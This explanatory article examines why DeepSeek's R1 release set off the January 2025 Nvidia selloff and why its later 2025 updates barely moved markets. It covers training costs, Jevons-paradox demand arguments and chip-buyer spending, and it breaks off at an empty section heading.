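# Why DeepSeek's Releases Stopped Moving Markets in the Year After R1

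## DeepSeek, the January 2025 selloff and the question asked a year later

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company based in Hangzhou. It develops large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and publishes them for others to run and adapt. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that the company said matched one of the best American systems at a low price. On 27 January the American chipmaker Nvidia lost about $589 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss of any company on Wall Street until then. DeepSeek kept releasing models for the rest of the year, but markets hardly moved, and by January 2026 financial journalists were asking why.

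### The company and its models

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023. He had set up the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2015 and moved into artificial intelligence through its quantitative trading models, according to an Associated Press profile in Newsday. High-Flyer owned DeepSeek and funded its work. DeepSeek has no listed shares, so investors who want to act on its news have to trade shares of other companies.

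A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that a computer uses to produce a reply piece by piece. Training sets those numbers from data, and inference is running the finished model each time somebody sends it a request. Both use computing power, or compute, and the amount depends on the number and quality of a company's chips and how long they run. Most of these chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, put Nvidia's share of the market for AI computing in data centres at more than 80%, so any claim about how much compute a model needs has implications for Nvidia's future sales.

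Training happens in stages, and the first took most of the computing time for DeepSeek's V3, released on 26 December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word). According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the first stage, a pass through 14.8 trillion tokens of data, took 2.664 million GPU hours. The chips were Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. Extending the length of text the model can handle took another 119,000 hours, and the last stage, which turned the raw model into a usable assistant, took 5,000.

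The product of that first stage is the base model, and in V3's case it accounts for about 96% of the hours. An update is a release that trains an existing base model further, or modifies it, without repeating the first stage. A company can therefore put out several updates for much less compute than one new base model would need. (The technical report also converts the hours into a cost of about $5.6 million, a sum that leaves out earlier research and experiments.)

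DeepSeek built R1 by training V3's base model to reason, or work through intermediate steps before answering. Earlier language models improved mainly when their developers used more compute in training. Reasoning models also give better answers when they use more compute at inference, as Kahn explained at the time. In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) said R1 performed on a par with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in mathematics, programming and reasoning tasks, and priced R1 at $2.19 per million output tokens.

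The company also published R1's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run the model, change it and sell products based on it. A model released this way is called open-weight, even if its developer keeps the training data private, as DeepSeek did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sold access to their leading models without releasing the weights, so a free rival of similar quality threatened their prices as well as Nvidia's orders.

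### The fall of 27 January 2025

V3 and R1 were both already public on the day of the crash. V3 and its technical report, with the low count of GPU hours, had been out for a month. DeepSeek had released its phone app on 15 January and R1 on 20 January. On Wednesday 22 January, two days after R1 came out, American AI shares rallied sharply because President Trump had announced Stargate, a private plan that he said would put $500 billion into AI infrastructure. By the following Monday, DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's wire report on the day's trading, *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (2025), mentions this near the top.

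This order of events suggests that shares fell when many investors noticed DeepSeek, rather than when the information first became available. It also complicates the later comparison, since shares could still react a week or a month after a quiet release day.

The table shows how far the fall spread. Its figures come from the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's report, Morningstar's *AI stock rout* (2025), the Associated Press's closing summary (2025) and, for the Nasdaq 100, Carmen Reinicke's Bloomberg article *Nvidia’s rally shows DeepSeek fears were unfounded a year later* (2026).

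| Share or index | Change on 27 January 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Marvell Technology (chips) | −19.1% | Hawaii Tribune-Herald |
| Broadcom (chips) | −17.4% | Hawaii Tribune-Herald |
| Nvidia (chips) | just under −17% | Hawaii Tribune-Herald |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.2% | Hawaii Tribune-Herald |
| SoftBank (Japanese technology investor) | −8.3% | Hawaii Tribune-Herald |
| ASML (Dutch maker of chipmaking machines) | −7% | Hawaii Tribune-Herald |
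| Alphabet (Google's parent) | −4.2% | Hawaii Tribune-Herald |
| Morningstar US Utilities Index | −3.6% | Morningstar |
| Nasdaq Composite | −3.1% | Associated Press |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3% | Reinicke |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | Hawaii Tribune-Herald |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | Associated Press |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | +0.7% | Associated Press |
| Meta | +1.9% | Morningstar |
| Apple | +3.3% | Morningstar |

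Investors sold shares in the companies that supply the AI build-out, including utilities that hoped to sell electricity to data centres, rather than the whole market. Many of them evidently bought other shares, as Morningstar's category of large, modestly priced "value" companies gained 1.69% that day. Among the companies that buy the chips, Alphabet and Microsoft fell by far less than their suppliers, and Meta, which was also spending heavily on data centres, rose. The pattern fits a worry that AI would need less hardware better than it fits a loss of faith in AI as a business.

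Reported figures for Nvidia's loss range from $589 billion (Reinicke) to $600 billion (Quartz), with the wire report at $593 billion and Kahn at nearly $600 billion. There is little dispute about the share price, which Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2025) recorded as closing at $118.42, down $24.20. Dividing the two more exact totals by $24.20 gives about 24.3 billion and 24.5 billion shares, so they probably differ because they used different share counts. On either figure, the loss was more than double the previous record, which Nvidia had set in September 2024. American shares lost roughly $1 trillion in total, and Nvidia accounted for about three-fifths of that.

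Some analysts rejected the reasoning behind the selloff almost immediately. Brian Colello of the research firm Morningstar kept his estimate of Nvidia's fair value at $130 a share. In Morningstar's review of the day, he argued that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply and that technology companies would keep buying all they could get, though he called a pause in their plans a risk worth watching. By his estimate, the selloff took the stock from about 10% overvalued to about 9% undervalued. On 28 January, in a note reported by Quartz, Dan Ives's team at the brokerage Wedbush called the scare a "head fake" that would be short-lived. Nvidia's shares recovered part of the loss that day.

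### The question in January 2026

In early January 2026, the business news channel CNBC compared that Monday with the months that followed. It counted seven DeepSeek updates since R1 and found that none had had a comparable effect on markets. DeepSeek's website lists six dated entries for model releases between March and December 2025. The last entry covers two models, V3.2 and its variant V3.2-Speciale, and counting those separately gives seven.

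CNBC's analysts included Colello and Ives, who had both dismissed the panic a year earlier and so had reason to defend that view. The others were Khandabattu and Chandrasekaran of the research firm Gartner, Platt of the investment bank D.A. Davidson, and the historian Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, a history of the semiconductor industry. According to the article, DeepSeek's new releases did not move markets as R1 had because they were incremental, US chip controls limited the company's compute, spending on AI had kept rising, and strong new American models had calmed investors.

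Miller made his own case at more length that month in an essay for Barron's, which Tufts University carries as *What We've Learned from the DeepSeek AI Shock, a Year Later* (2026). He argued that investors sold because they misread R1 as proof that good models no longer needed many chips, when the cost of running AI was already falling across the industry and DeepSeek's savings were one instance of it. Reasoning models also use a lot of compute, and developers had added reasoning on top of ever larger first-stage training. Miller took Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, as evidence that more compute still produced better models. He also cited DeepSeek's paper on V3.2, which listed lower training compute as one reason the model trailed its closed American rivals.

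That last point is more convincing than the rest of the essay because DeepSeek had no incentive to make it. Miller's broader claim, that American companies kept their lead by every available measure, is harder to assess, and he conceded that there is little data on who uses which model.

Around the anniversary of the crash, Reinicke wrote in Bloomberg that the idea that had frightened investors, that AI was much easier and cheaper to develop than everyone had imagined, was "largely a mirage so far". Her main evidence was capital expenditure, the money companies put into long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. In January 2025 investors had feared that the hyperscalers, the companies that run very large data centres, would cut this spending. Analysts now expected Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to spend roughly $475 billion between them in 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google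 DeepMind, spoke of a "massive overreaction", although he was hardly a neutral judge because he ran a competing laboratory.

Reinicke wrote that Nvidia's shares had risen 58% since the selloff. If that gain is measured from the selloff day's close of $118.42, a buyer who had paid $142.62 the previous Friday was ahead by about 31%. Even that smaller gain largely contradicts the prediction that cheap models would ruin the chip trade. But Reinicke also cited Allen Bond, a portfolio manager at Jensen Investment Management, who thought DeepSeek had shown that effective AI does not always require the newest and fastest chips. Her article reported other worries, about bottlenecks, overbuilding and circular deals between AI companies, which could hurt Nvidia regardless of what DeepSeek did.

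Bloomberg judged whether R1 justified the panic of January 2025, while CNBC asked about the releases that came after. Investors may have been wrong in January 2025 and still have had good reason to react to a later model, or they may have been right then and seen nothing new since. A rising Nvidia share price cannot settle either question, because it reflects all the news about the company, and DeepSeek's releases were a very small part of that news.

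### The explanations to test

The simplest explanation is that the later releases were small improvements, though the response to V4 seems to count against it. R1 made investors reconsider what a Chinese laboratory could do with limited hardware, and an update with better test scores or a lower price gave them no reason to do so again. If so, a newly trained base model should revive some of the reaction. DeepSeek previewed one, V4, in April 2026, but BusinessWorld carried a report from Beijing that described the market's response as subdued.

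A shortage of compute may explain why DeepSeek's releases were incremental. A company that cannot buy enough advanced chips will find it hard to train a larger base model and will tend to improve the one it has. If so, the chip controls caused the incremental releases, and the two are not independent reasons for the muted market reaction. This explanation depends on how short of chips DeepSeek was, which outsiders have disputed since the week of the crash. Kahn reported a claim by Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, that DeepSeek had secret access to 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far more powerful hardware than it had acknowledged using.

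Rising spending affected investors differently. The case for selling Nvidia was a forecast that its customers would buy less. Each new budget from Meta or Microsoft tested that forecast, and after several larger ones, a shareholder could read about another cheap Chinese model and focus on Nvidia's orders instead. The new American models similarly supported the belief that more compute produces better models. As long as the companies with the most chips also had the best models, the spending looked sensible. Both explanations could hold even if DeepSeek's own work was strong.

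The four reasons leave out another possibility, that R1's success could surprise investors only once. According to BusinessWorld, analysts widely saw the original shock as a "black swan" that forced a sudden repricing of assumptions about cost, competition and China's ability to innovate. After January 2025, investors knew that a Chinese company could produce a cheap and capable model and give it away. Share prices presumably reflected this, so investors would have learned less from even a very good successor than they did from R1.

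## Why a cheap model cut Nvidia's value, and what happened to chip spending

A share price depends on the profits that investors expect a company to earn. Nvidia had reported no fall in sales when its shares dropped 17% on 27 January 2025, so the drop meant that investors now expected lower profits. DeepSeek had apparently trained a model about as good as OpenAI's o1 for very little money, which suggested that a good model needs fewer chips than people had assumed. If so, the companies building AI would buy fewer or cheaper chips, and Nvidia would earn less.

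On the day of the sell-off, Nolan (2025) reported in *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek is threatening Nvidia’s AI dominance* that some estimates put R1's development cost at 3% to 5% of o1's. Kate Leaman of the broker AvaTrade told Nolan that investors feared for Nvidia's dominance because its valuation relied so heavily on AI demand. Javier Correonero, an equity analyst at Morningstar, said that if the big technology companies cut their capital expenditure plans, all their suppliers would grow more slowly. Eric Diton of the Wealth Alliance remembered the first reaction as "oh my God, this could be done way cheaper" in Reinicke's anniversary article.

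Even if DeepSeek was truthful about its costs, the conclusion about Nvidia could still have been wrong, because that conclusion also depended on what other companies would do with the savings.

### What V3 and R1 cost to train

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* is the source of DeepSeek's cost figure. It puts V3's three training stages at 2.788 million H800 chip-hours and assumes a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, for a total of $5.576 million. The first stage accounts for $5.328 million, the second, which covered longer texts, for $238,000, and the final stage for $10,000. DeepSeek mostly ran its own data centres, so the total is what those hours would have cost at market rent and is a poor guide to what the company had paid for its machines.

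DeepSeek wrote in the same document that the sum covers only the official training of V3. It excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, which remove or change one part of a design to see what it contributes. Bank of America's analysts still called the claim "misleading", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, because it omitted the costs of research, algorithms and data. Nathan Lambert was fairer to the company. He first wrote in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* that the cited numbers were "not yet true", then added a note that he mostly meant the public's reading of them, since DeepSeek had stated the exclusions itself. The mistake was comparing the rent for one training run with an American laboratory's whole budget.

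The reported GPU hours look plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates V3's training data from its size, using a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, and gets 13.4 trillion tokens, compared with the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek reported. General formulas for training cost then predict about 2.5 million GPU hours, 10% below DeepSeek's count. The predicted cost is only $2.9 million because the paper assumes cheaper computing. This kind of check cannot catch every misstatement. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took the $6 million at face value but pointed out that outsiders can verify a model's size, though not how many tokens it was trained on.

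Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with comparable or worse results, took 30.84 million hours to train on the more capable H100 chip, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). If the count for V3 is right, that is 11 times as many hours as V3 needed. V3's saving compared with the best American models was probably smaller. Amodei put the training cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars, and said the model remained well ahead of V3 on some important tasks.

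Amodei also argued that a saving of this size was ordinary. He estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was behind the leading American models by roughly a factor of two in training cost. A model of its quality should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier. Both factors are guesses by the head of a competing company, but Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) cited the same fourfold rate in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They also pointed out that Google had released a reasoning model, Gemini Flash 2.0 Thinking, a month before R1 and at a lower price, with none of the hype. If cheap reasoning models were bad for Nvidia in themselves, Google's should have worried investors too.

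DeepSeek gave no cost figure for R1 in January 2025. Patel and colleagues suspected that the company withheld it to avoid revealing how many chips it had. The peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), published in Nature that September, reported 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 rate. DeepSeek had run 512 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, and for about 80 hours to train R1. Preparing example answers for the model to imitate took another 5,000 chip hours.

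The $294,000 covers only the work that DeepSeek added to V3's base model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that the base model cost roughly another $6 million. The Reuters report in CTV News compared the $294,000 with figures for American rivals, which is fair only if those figures also exclude the base model. V3 and R1 together cost about $5.87 million, of which R1 accounts for 5%. The low R1 figure is evidence against the suspicion that DeepSeek was hiding a very large R1 training run, although it excludes earlier trials on a smaller model. It also fits Amodei's guess that R1 was very cheap to make once V3 existed.

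### What DeepSeek spent on hardware

Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, along with H20s, which Nvidia could still sell in China at the time. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate. More cautiously, they said they were confident that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

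Amodei estimated about $1 billion for 50,000 chips. He took the number of chips from press reports and the mix of types from SemiAnalysis, so his figure does not confirm that firm's. He also corrected his earlier statements that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, which Alexandr Wang had also claimed a few days before the crash.

If DeepSeek had 50,000 chips and could have used all of them at once, training V3 would have taken about 56 hours. A company also needs chips for experiments, failed runs and serving customers, and High-Flyer used some of DeepSeek's capacity for trading. The $5.576 million bill for the final run therefore does not show that a laboratory can manage with few chips, and DeepSeek seems to have had many. Investors were still right that it had done more with less, since Amodei guessed that the major American companies had two to three times as many chips.

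### How cheaper AI can raise spending on chips

If DeepSeek's methods reduced the chip time needed for each AI task, and every other company copied them, chip sales would depend on how much more AI people used at the lower price.

If a piece of AI work has price P and customers buy quantity Q, spending is P × Q. If the price falls by a factor of k and use rises by a factor of kᵉ, the new spending is (P ÷ k) × (Q × kᵉ), or kᵉ⁻¹ times the old spending. The exponent e is the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly use responds to price. (Economists usually write it with a minus sign, because use rises as price falls.) The table shows a tenfold fall in price, which is realistic because DeepSeek planned to charge other firms less than a tenth of Anthropic's price for Claude, according to the Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons*.

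| Elasticity (e) | Use after a tenfold price fall | Spending compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 32% |
| 0.78 | 6.0 times as much | 60% |
| 1.0 | 10 times as much | 100% |
| 1.1 | 12.6 times as much | 126% |
| 1.3 | 20 times as much | 200% |

If the elasticity is below one, the investors of January 2025 were right that cheaper AI shrinks the market, but if it is above one, the market grows. The same formula gives spending on chips when AI gets cheaper because each task needs less chip time, provided chip prices don't change and customers get the whole saving.

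A company can also cut prices by accepting a thinner profit margin. Each task still needs as much chip time as before, so every additional task adds to demand for chips. Even with an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold price cut of this sort would more than triple chip use. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek was charging no more than its costs in order to win customers. If so, part of its low price was bad for OpenAI and Anthropic but good for Nvidia. Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling", and was more confident that R1 did no harm to Nvidia than that it did no harm to AI companies.

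The case of an elasticity above one is called the Jevons paradox, after the English economist William Stanley Jevons. In *The Coal Question* (1865), he argued that more efficient engines would use up England's coal faster rather than make it last longer. A more efficient engine makes power cheaper, so people find new uses for it in mines, factories, railways and ships, and total coal consumption rises.

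Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, applied the idea to AI on the day of the selloff. "Jevons paradox strikes again!" he wrote in a post reproduced by Fortune (2025), predicting that use would "skyrocket" as AI became more efficient and accessible. Three Bank of America analysts used the term in a note the next day, and Correonero offered it to Nolan as the optimistic alternative to a cut in spending. Nadella had a reason to favour it, because investors expected to question him two days later about Microsoft's AI budget. Patel and colleagues thought the paradox was overhyped but closer to reality than talk of excess capacity. They had already seen the new models push up prices for H100 and H200 chips.

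The history of the idea is a reason to apply it cautiously. NPR Illinois' *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* (2025) explains that economists now speak of a "rebound effect". A driver with a more efficient car drives somewhat further, which uses up part of the fuel saved. The paradox occurs only if the extra driving uses more fuel than the efficiency saves, and most economists who study modern energy markets find that the rebound is far smaller than that. The paradox did not hold for farm labor either. Machines made food much cheaper to produce, but people could eat only so much more, and agriculture's share of American workers fell from 40% around 1900 to less than 2%.

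### Measuring demand for AI

Economists have since tried to measure the elasticity for AI, and their estimates are close to one. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. Several companies often run the same open-weight model there at different prices. The paper examines how use changed as those prices moved from day to day, and finds elasticities just above one.

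Despite this apparent support for Nadella, Demirer and colleagues concluded that the Jevons paradox was unlikely to operate across the market in the short run. A company that lowers its price attracts customers from others running the same model, and this switching adds nothing to total use, so the elasticity for the whole market should be lower than for a single seller.

Lisk (2026) also studied OpenRouter and estimated an average elasticity of about 0.78 or about 1.10, depending on the assumed size of the potential market, including customers who had bought nothing. As the table shows, a tenfold price cut would reduce spending by 40% at the lower value and increase it by 26% at the higher one. The estimate is too sensitive to this assumption to settle the argument about chips.

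Customers also switched when OpenAI discounted two of its GPT-5.6 models in the summer of 2026. During the discount, daily use of Luna, the cheapest model, rose 13.8-fold on OpenRouter, and use of the mid-range Terra rose 5.6-fold. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* attributes most of OpenAI's gain in market share to customers who switched from other laboratories.

These estimates describe how customers respond within days or weeks, mainly on one marketplace. They leave out new products that become worth building only after prices have fallen for some time. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) applies the same condition as the formula above, that total spending rises only if the elasticity exceeds one, but allows demand itself to change over time. As prices fall, businesses adopt agents, which are programs that call a model many times to complete one job.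 Each job uses far more tokens than a single chatbot question, so demand at any given price rises.

Customers also buy better models when they can afford them. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. But the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant in 2025, because they kept moving to more capable models. When the average price is stable, spending rises with use. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures that businesses' spending on access to models more than doubled in the first half of 2025, from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion.

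Amodei described the same behaviour in companies that train models. In his illustration, $1 million might pay for a model that solves 20% of important coding tasks, $10 million for one that solves 40%, and $100 million for one that solves 60%. An idea that doubles efficiency cuts the cost of the 40% model to $5 million. Amodei expected companies to put the whole saving into a better model rather than halve their spending, and usually to spend more than before, because a more capable system was worth so much to them. This is a strong argument against the investors' reasoning, but it holds only while more compute keeps improving the models and somebody is willing to pay for it.

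### What the chip buyers did

Capital expenditure rose. American hyperscalers spent roughly $340 billion on AI in 2025, according to a JPMorgan figure in Miller's essay at Tufts. In January 2026, analysts expected four of them to spend $475 billion that year. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second covers all capital expenditure, but plans clearly kept growing. In July, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said his company alone would spend $220 billion in 2026 and still lack the capacity to meet demand, according to a Fortune report cited by the investor Tomasz Tunguz in *There's not enough AI*. That is 46% of the January forecast for all four companies.

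The Nasdaq 100 made up its losses within days of the selloff, according to Sherwood News' *One year after the DeepSeek freak, the AI industry has adjusted*. Suppliers benefited widely, and a year after the selloff Broadcom was up 65% and Alphabet 75%. Memory and storage makers, including Micron and Western Digital, were the biggest winners in the S&P 500 in 2025.

Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion in October 2025. Based on about 24.4 billion shares, it had been worth roughly $3.5 trillion on the Friday before the selloff and $2.9 trillion at Monday's close, a loss of $589 billion. By October it had gained about $2.1 trillion from that Monday's close, more than three times the loss.

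Sales are better evidence than the share price, because the original forecast was about sales. In November 2025 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $57.0 billion, up from $35.1 billion a year earlier. Data-centre sales made up $51.2 billion, or about 90%. Net income was $31.9 billion, 56% of revenue, so Nvidia had evidently not sacrificed profit to keep sales up. Investors who sold in January 2025 because they expected Nvidia's customers to buy less that year were wrong.

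### How much the spending proves

The evidence does not show that cheaper models caused the increase, or that the elasticity is above one. The formula describes a price change with everything else held constant, but much else changed. Reasoning models and agents used more compute per task, companies feared falling behind each other, and better models attracted customers who would not have used the older ones at any price. If a tenfold price fall with an elasticity of 0.5 reduced spending to 32% of its old level, while these other forces multiplied demand by five, spending would still be 58% higher than before. An observer who saw only the total might attribute the increase to the Jevons paradox.

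The 2025 figures are a particularly weak test of whether R1 reduced chip spending, because some of the plans predated the panic. Meta had already announced capital expenditure of $65 billion, and OpenAI was already co-leading Stargate. The 2026 budgets are better evidence, since companies drew them up after months of studying DeepSeek's published methods, and they chose to spend more. A later DeepSeek model could be further evidence that good models can be cheap to train, but by then shareholders had seen how chip buyers responded to that news.

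High spending can also be a mistake. A company that builds a data centre is betting on demand several years away, and Nvidia counts the company's payments as revenue even if customers never use the building. In January 2026, investors feared both overbuilding and circular deals, in which a chipmaker might, for example, fund its own sales by investing in an AI company that then buys its chips. They especially doubted that OpenAI could spend the more than $1 trillion it had committed to infrastructure. Jassy's remark about lacking capacity is evidence against overbuilding, at least at Amazon in mid-2026, though he was also defending a very large budget. If the spending proves excessive, Nvidia's sales could fall for reasons that have little to do with DeepSeek.

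The other fear of January 2025, that cheap open-weight models would push down the prices of American ones, has proved more accurate. By the summer of 2026, these models were pressuring OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their higher prices, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). OpenAI cut the price of Luna by about 80%, to 20 cents per million input tokens, and the price of Terra by 20%, but did not change the price of its strongest version, Sol. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) describes companies that were limiting their use of AI because their bills had grown too large, and looking for cheaper models from DeepSeek and its Chinese rival Moonshot. If enough customers did the same, demand for chips could eventually fall too. But in July 2026, Jassy said Amazon was still short of capacity.

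## The seven updates DeepSeek released in 2025

CNBC's first explanation was that DeepSeek had released only updates since R1. Its article, which Vietnam Star reprinted, did not name the seven updates. The table below reconstructs them from DeepSeek's *Change Log* and release notes, counting the two models of 1 December separately. The last column covers DeepSeek's API, the paid service that lets other companies' software send requests to a model on DeepSeek's servers.

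| Update | Date in 2025 | What DeepSeek started from | API price |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3-0324 | 24 March | V3 | No change announced |
| R1-0528 | 28 May | R1 | Output still $2.19 per million tokens |
| V3.1 | 21 August | V3's base model | New price list from 5 September, off-peak discounts ended |
| V3.1-Terminus | 22 September | V3.1 | No change announced |
| V3.2-Exp | 29 September | V3.1-Terminus | Cut by more than half |
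| V3.2 | 1 December | V3.1-Terminus, with the changes made for V3.2-Exp | No change announced |
| V3.2-Speciale | 1 December | The same base as V3.2 | Same as V3.2 |

The count leaves out specialised models that DeepSeek published that year, including Prover-V2, which writes proofs that a computer can check; OCR, which reads text in images; and Math-V2, which writes and checks proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. DeepSeek left them off its main list of releases, and none of them replaced the model behind its chatbot. Math-V2 did affect the main line, because DeepSeek used its data and training method for V3.2-Speciale.

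### What each update changed

DeepSeek released V3-0324 without an announcement and left the file that normally explains a release empty. The blogger and software developer Simon Willison was the first to report the release, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license* (2025). V3 was DeepSeek's general-purpose model and R1 was its reasoning model, yet the new V3 improved most at reasoning. Its score on AIME, a competition exam for American school students who are strong at mathematics, rose from 39.6% to 59.4%. DeepSeek also matched the model's Chinese writing to R1's style, which suggests that the company was using what it had learned from R1 to improve V3.

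In a release note dated a day later, DeepSeek (2025) told developers they could use the API as before, and moved V3's weights to the permissive MIT licence it already used for R1. Despite the quiet launch, customers of the marketplace OpenRouter ran 7.27 trillion tokens through V3-0324 during 2025, the fifth-highest total for any model, according to ITPro's *DeepSeek rocked Silicon Valley in January 2025* (2026).

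R1-0528 arrived just as quietly. DeepSeek put it on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, with no official announcement or technical documentation, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *China's DeepSeek boosts AI competition with R1 model upgrade* (2025). DeepSeek called it a minor version upgrade in the model card, a short technical description reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *DeepSeek R1 0528*. The company had used more compute and better algorithms in the last stage of training. R1-0528 scored 87.5% on the 2025 AIME, up from 70% for the original R1, so the share of wrong answers fell by more than half.

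Much of that gain came from longer reasoning. R1-0528 used an average of 23,000 tokens per AIME question, up from 12,000, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSeek R1-0528 arrives in powerful open source challenge to OpenAI o3*. *DeepSeek-R1's update leads all open models* lists an output price of $2.19 per million tokens, the same as R1's in January. At that price, customers paid 5.0 cents for the tokens used on an average AIME question, up from 2.6 cents with the old model.

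In August, DeepSeek merged its V3 and R1 lines into V3.1, a single model that users could switch between a thinking mode, which reasons before it answers, and a faster mode that replies directly. The larger improvement was in agent tasks. In the model card, DeepSeek reported that V3.1 scored 66.0% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in existing software, compared with 45.4% for V3-0324 and 44.6% for R1-0528. DeepSeek ran these tests in its own framework, so the scores are better for comparing its models with one another than with other companies' models.

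On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields, however, V3.1's thinking mode scored 15.9%, slightly below R1-0528's 17.7%. The testing firm Artificial Analysis also found that V3.1, unlike GPT-5 and other competitors, could not call outside software functions while reasoning. It expected this to limit V3.1 substantially as an agent, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek's first hybrid model V3.1 outperforms its R1 reasoning model on benchmarks* (2025).

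The new prices for V3.1 started at $0.07 per million input tokens. In the release note, DeepSeek (2025) also ended its off-peak discounts.

V3.1-Terminus was the smallest of the seven updates. Users had complained that V3.1 mixed Chinese and English and sometimes produced stray characters, and DeepSeek reduced both problems. It also tuned the model for coding and web research. The reported score rose from 31.3% to 36.7% on Terminal-bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, but fell from 49.2% to 45.0% on a test of web research in Chinese.

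A week later, DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, which it designed to lower costs rather than improve answers. The model introduced sparse attention, which compares each token with a selected few earlier ones instead of all of them. DeepSeek matched the training setup to that of Terminus to isolate the effect of this change. The two models performed about equally well. V3.2-Exp scored 89.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 88.4% for Terminus, and 19.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 21.7%.

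DeepSeek cut its API prices by more than 50% on the same day (DeepSeek, 2025), and some fell by as much as 75%, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek slashes API prices by up to 75 percent*. This was arguably the most relevant release of the year for anyone who still believed that cheaper AI was bad for Nvidia, even though the model was no more capable than its predecessor.

V3.2, released in December, kept the design of V3.2-Exp and added much more training at the final stage. DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 artificial environments and 85,000 tasks for the model to practise using tools. It also taught the model to reason while using them, which removed the limitation that Artificial Analysis had found in V3.1.

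For V3.2-Speciale, DeepSeek trained only on reasoning problems and relaxed the penalty for long answers. Speciale was closer to an experiment than a product, since it could not use tools and DeepSeek (2025) offered it through the API for only two weeks, until 15 December. DeepSeek also published the weights, so anyone could keep running it.

### Why these were updates

All seven models descend from the base model that DeepSeek trained for V3 in 2024. V3.1 has the same structure and size as V3. The only architectural change from V3.1-Terminus to V3.2 was sparse attention, which DeepSeek added by training the existing model further.

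That further training was still substantial. For V3.1, DeepSeek repeated the stage that teaches the model to handle long texts, using far more data than it had in that stage for V3. One phase used 630 billion tokens and the next 209 billion, a total of 839 billion, or 5.7% of the 14.8 trillion tokens in V3's first stage. The switch to sparse attention took another 946 billion, bringing the additional training to about 12% of the original data.

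The share of compute was probably larger than the share of tokens, because each token in a long document generally takes more work to process. V3's own long-text stage used about 126 billion tokens and 119,000 chip hours, or roughly five times as many hours per token as the first stage. For V3.1, DeepSeek made the first phase of that work ten times as long and the second phase 3.3 times as long. At V3's efficiency, this would have taken between 390,000 and 1.2 million chip hours, or 15% to 45% of the hours in V3's first stage. The range is rough, and DeepSeek may have become more efficient since V3. But V3.1 probably took more compute than the 5.7% figure suggests, though still much less than a new base model of the same size.

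DeepSeek also put far more compute into the last stage of training. For V3, that stage took 5,000 GPU hours, or about 0.2% of the time spent on the first. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the paper that accompanied the December release, reports that V3.2's last stage used more than 10% as much compute as the first stage. If that means V3's original first stage, V3.2's last stage took at least 266,000 hours. R1 needed only 147,000 hours on top of V3, so the December update may well have involved more new training than R1 did.

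The lack of a new base model cannot be the whole reason that DeepSeek's seven releases after R1 had so little effect on markets. CNBC's explanation was that these releases only updated V3 and R1 and were not entirely new models. But R1, which set off the January selloff, was itself an update to V3. ITPro describes it as a fine-tuned version.

DeepSeek also reported a large improvement from a later update, in July 2026. It repeated only the last stage of training for V4-Flash, the smaller of its two V4 models, and kept the architecture and size the same. The updated model's reported results were far above those of the preview version of the larger V4-Pro.

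A better explanation may be that R1 added an ability to V3 that few models had in January 2025, and DeepSeek released it for free. The later updates mostly improved abilities DeepSeek's models already had, or added ones American models had first. For example, DeepSeek added reasoning with tools in December 2025, but OpenAI's customers could already use it in August.

### Whether the updates were incremental

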